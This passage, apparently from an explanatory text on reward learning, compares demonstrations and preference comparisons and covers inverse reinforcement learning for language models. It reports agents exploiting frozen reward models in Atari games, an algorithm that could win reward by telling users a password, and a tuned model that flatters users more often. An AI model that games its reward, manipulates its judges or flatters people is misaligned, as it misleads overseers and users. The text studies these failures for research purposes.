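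In the robot experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked using the true reward, so the ranking was more accurate than a person's would be. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX tolerates errors in the ranking, and that it can also learn by watching a novice improve, treating later attempts as better. So a learner can surpass its demonstrator without anyone comparing clips during training, as long as it has some other evidence about which behaviour is better.

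Language models made comparisons much easier to set up. A model can write two answers to the same prompt in seconds, and a person can read both. In the 2017 robot tasks, the two clips usually started from different situations, which made them harder to compare. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as sampling several answers to a prompt, collecting people's preferences among them, and tuning the model on the result.

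For language models, the stronger reasons to prefer comparisons are that people can judge answers they could not have written, and that they judge the mistakes the model itself makes. The lack of a world model is not a reason, because the state is the text so far and an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), so the result is certain. Demonstrations are also plentiful, since people have written so much.

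### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Since both methods use the Boltzmann formula, a comparison and a demonstration differ mainly in the options the person chose from. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends this idea to other kinds of feedback. For each kind, the researcher specifies the person's options and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The formula then gives the probability of the person's choice under any candidate reward.

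| What the person does | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The path they showed |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
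| Says "Do not go into the water" | Every instruction they could have given | Any path that obeys the instruction |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | Any past behaviour that leads to that state |

A robot that stands still obeys the instruction about the water, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because it includes the other instructions the person could have given. A person's choice of feedback type is also evidence of what they want. Someone who switches a robot off could have pushed its arm instead, so the robot should infer that a small correction would not have been enough.

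If the choices are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In the environments that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* tested, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments. Ibarz and colleagues had already chosen the same order by hand. A person who demonstrates 25 steps, with 18 possible actions at each step, selects one of about 10³¹ sequences, which could convey up to 104 bits of information, while a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit.

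Comparisons do have one advantage in this framework. The researchers know what the person's options were because they showed the person both clips, so they can't repeat the robot's mistake about the commuter's bus journeys.

### Ambiguities that remain

The scale of the reward is still arbitrary, and both Atari studies normalised it. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also doesn't affect the comparison between two clips of equal length.

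Comparisons can, however, reveal differences that optimal behaviour cannot. Earlier, the two-state agent's original reward of 1 for each step that starts in B and its shaped version led to the same policy. They give opposite answers to a question about single moves:

| Clip | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves A for B | 0 | 9 |
| The agent leaves B for A | 1 | −9 |

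Someone who adds up the original reward within each clip would prefer the clip in which the agent leaves B, even though B is the place they like. Most people would probably choose the other clip, because the agent is heading the right way. Annotators who credited progress in Enduro were also judging clips by where they led. The reward model is fitted as if annotators were adding up reward, so it learns to reward the agent for getting there. This does no harm in the two-state world, but in the 2018 Atari experiments, annotators who rewarded promising exploration created the traps described above.

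Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Value Alignment Verification*. A person can verify that a robot's aims lead only to behaviour that is best for the person by asking the robot to compare trajectories, provided the robot is perfectly rational and its reward uses the same known features as the person's. Asking only what the robot would do in each state cannot establish this exactly. The theorem supports the idea that comparisons carry extra information, but its assumptions are as strong as those behind the early IRL proofs.

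Preference comparisons also leave Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved. If an annotator prefers confident answers, the comparisons don't show whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random noise but otherwise treats the preference as what the annotator values.

### What comparisons left out

Comparisons reveal only the preferences someone asks about, whereas Russell wanted machines to learn from all human behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives examples of what a robot could learn without asking. Shoes lined up by the front door suggest that somebody cares about tidiness, and an untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people avoid walking on the carpet. Annotators comparing clips would reveal these preferences only if the clips happened to show shoes or a carpet.

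Most systems also dropped explicit uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but they trained the policy on the models' average score. Suppose three reward models score plan A at 1, 1 and 1, and plan B at 5, 5 and −4. The averages are 1 and 2, so the policy learns plan B, although one model predicts a bad result. Russell's proposed robot would treat the disagreement as a reason to ask a person. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, because choosing clips by disagreement had worked no better than choosing them at random.

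A policy trained as if the reward model were certain can exploit the model's errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When annotators kept giving feedback during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation.

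Continuing feedback brings back the risk that the agent will influence its judges. Armstrong and colleagues cite the example of an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm's best strategy is to tell the user the password. An agent playing Pong has no such opportunity, so the Atari results provide little evidence about this risk.

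### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

IRL returned to language models both as a way to train them and as a way to examine what training had done. Models ordinarily learn to imitate text by raising the probability of each next token, which is behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, added a second term to the loss:

loss = −log π(a | s) + λ × ( log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′) )²

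Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, v is a learned estimate of value, and λ is the weight of the new term. The expression in brackets has the form of Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that explain a policy. The new term keeps this reward small on the demonstrated text and connects each token to the value of what follows. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary cloning.

They tested the method on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It slightly improved results on summaries, mathematics problems and translation, and made outputs more varied. The gains were larger with longer texts and smaller datasets, as expected if cloning errors accumulate. For the largest model in their timing test, each training update took 1,355 milliseconds instead of 1,031. Letting the model generate new text during training would have added another 1,823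 milliseconds. In one test, generating new text made the outputs more varied but hardly more accurate. A likely reason is that the model can't delete a token, so it gets little practice in recovering from mistakes.

They also checked whether a version of the inferred reward trained partly on the model's own outputs predicts answer quality. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

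| Task | Measure of quality | Reward from IRL | Reward from cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Words shared with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Phrases shared with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer, using a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two measures give higher scores to answers that resemble human-written text, which is what the demonstrations contain. The figure for mathematics may be low because only the final number counts. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore help to judge answers, but these results don't show that it captures what people value in them.

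Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used IRL to recover the reward a language model was trained on. They trained models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language with a known reward, then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward used in training.

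That last result shows a weakness in the test. A faithful copy of the training reward would reproduce that reward's mistakes, so higher accuracy is not evidence of a better copy. The researchers had also sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting the reward, so the experiment shows that the method can find an aim its users already suspect, which is easier than discovering an unexpected one.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking learned rewards against models of how people infer each other's goals, which would bring inverse planning into the examination of RLHF. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after tuning, with the aim of detecting reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. It assumes that

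P(answer after tuning) ∝ P(answer before tuning) × exp(reward / β)

A network learns to identify the tuned model's answer in a set where the original model generated all the others. The sum over all possible answers cancels, as it does in a preference comparison.

Suppose a model flattered the user in 10% of its answers to a prompt before tuning and in 40% afterwards. The odds of flattery rose from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6, so the inferred reward for flattery is β × log 6, or 1.79β, higher than for a plain answer. Designers who had meant to reward accuracy would have reason to investigate. But if the model had flattered users 40% of the time both before and after, the inferred difference would be zero, because the method can detect only what tuning changed.

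### What each does in training now

Comparisons have replaced demonstrations mainly as the source of the reward, while most of the behaviour still comes from demonstrations. In the procedure Wulfmeier and colleagues described in 2024, a language model first learns to predict huge amounts of existing text, then imitates a smaller set of good answers. Comparisons come afterwards, when the model can already write answers worth comparing. Even then, training usually penalises the model for moving too far from the version that learned by imitation.

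Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents in the same order for a similar reason, since comparisons were of little use in Montezuma's Revenge until the agent had imitated someone who could play. Robots depend on demonstrations even more, because a household robot like those controlled by π0.5 cannot try thousands of bad ways to carry a glass as easily as a language model can write thousands of bad answers.
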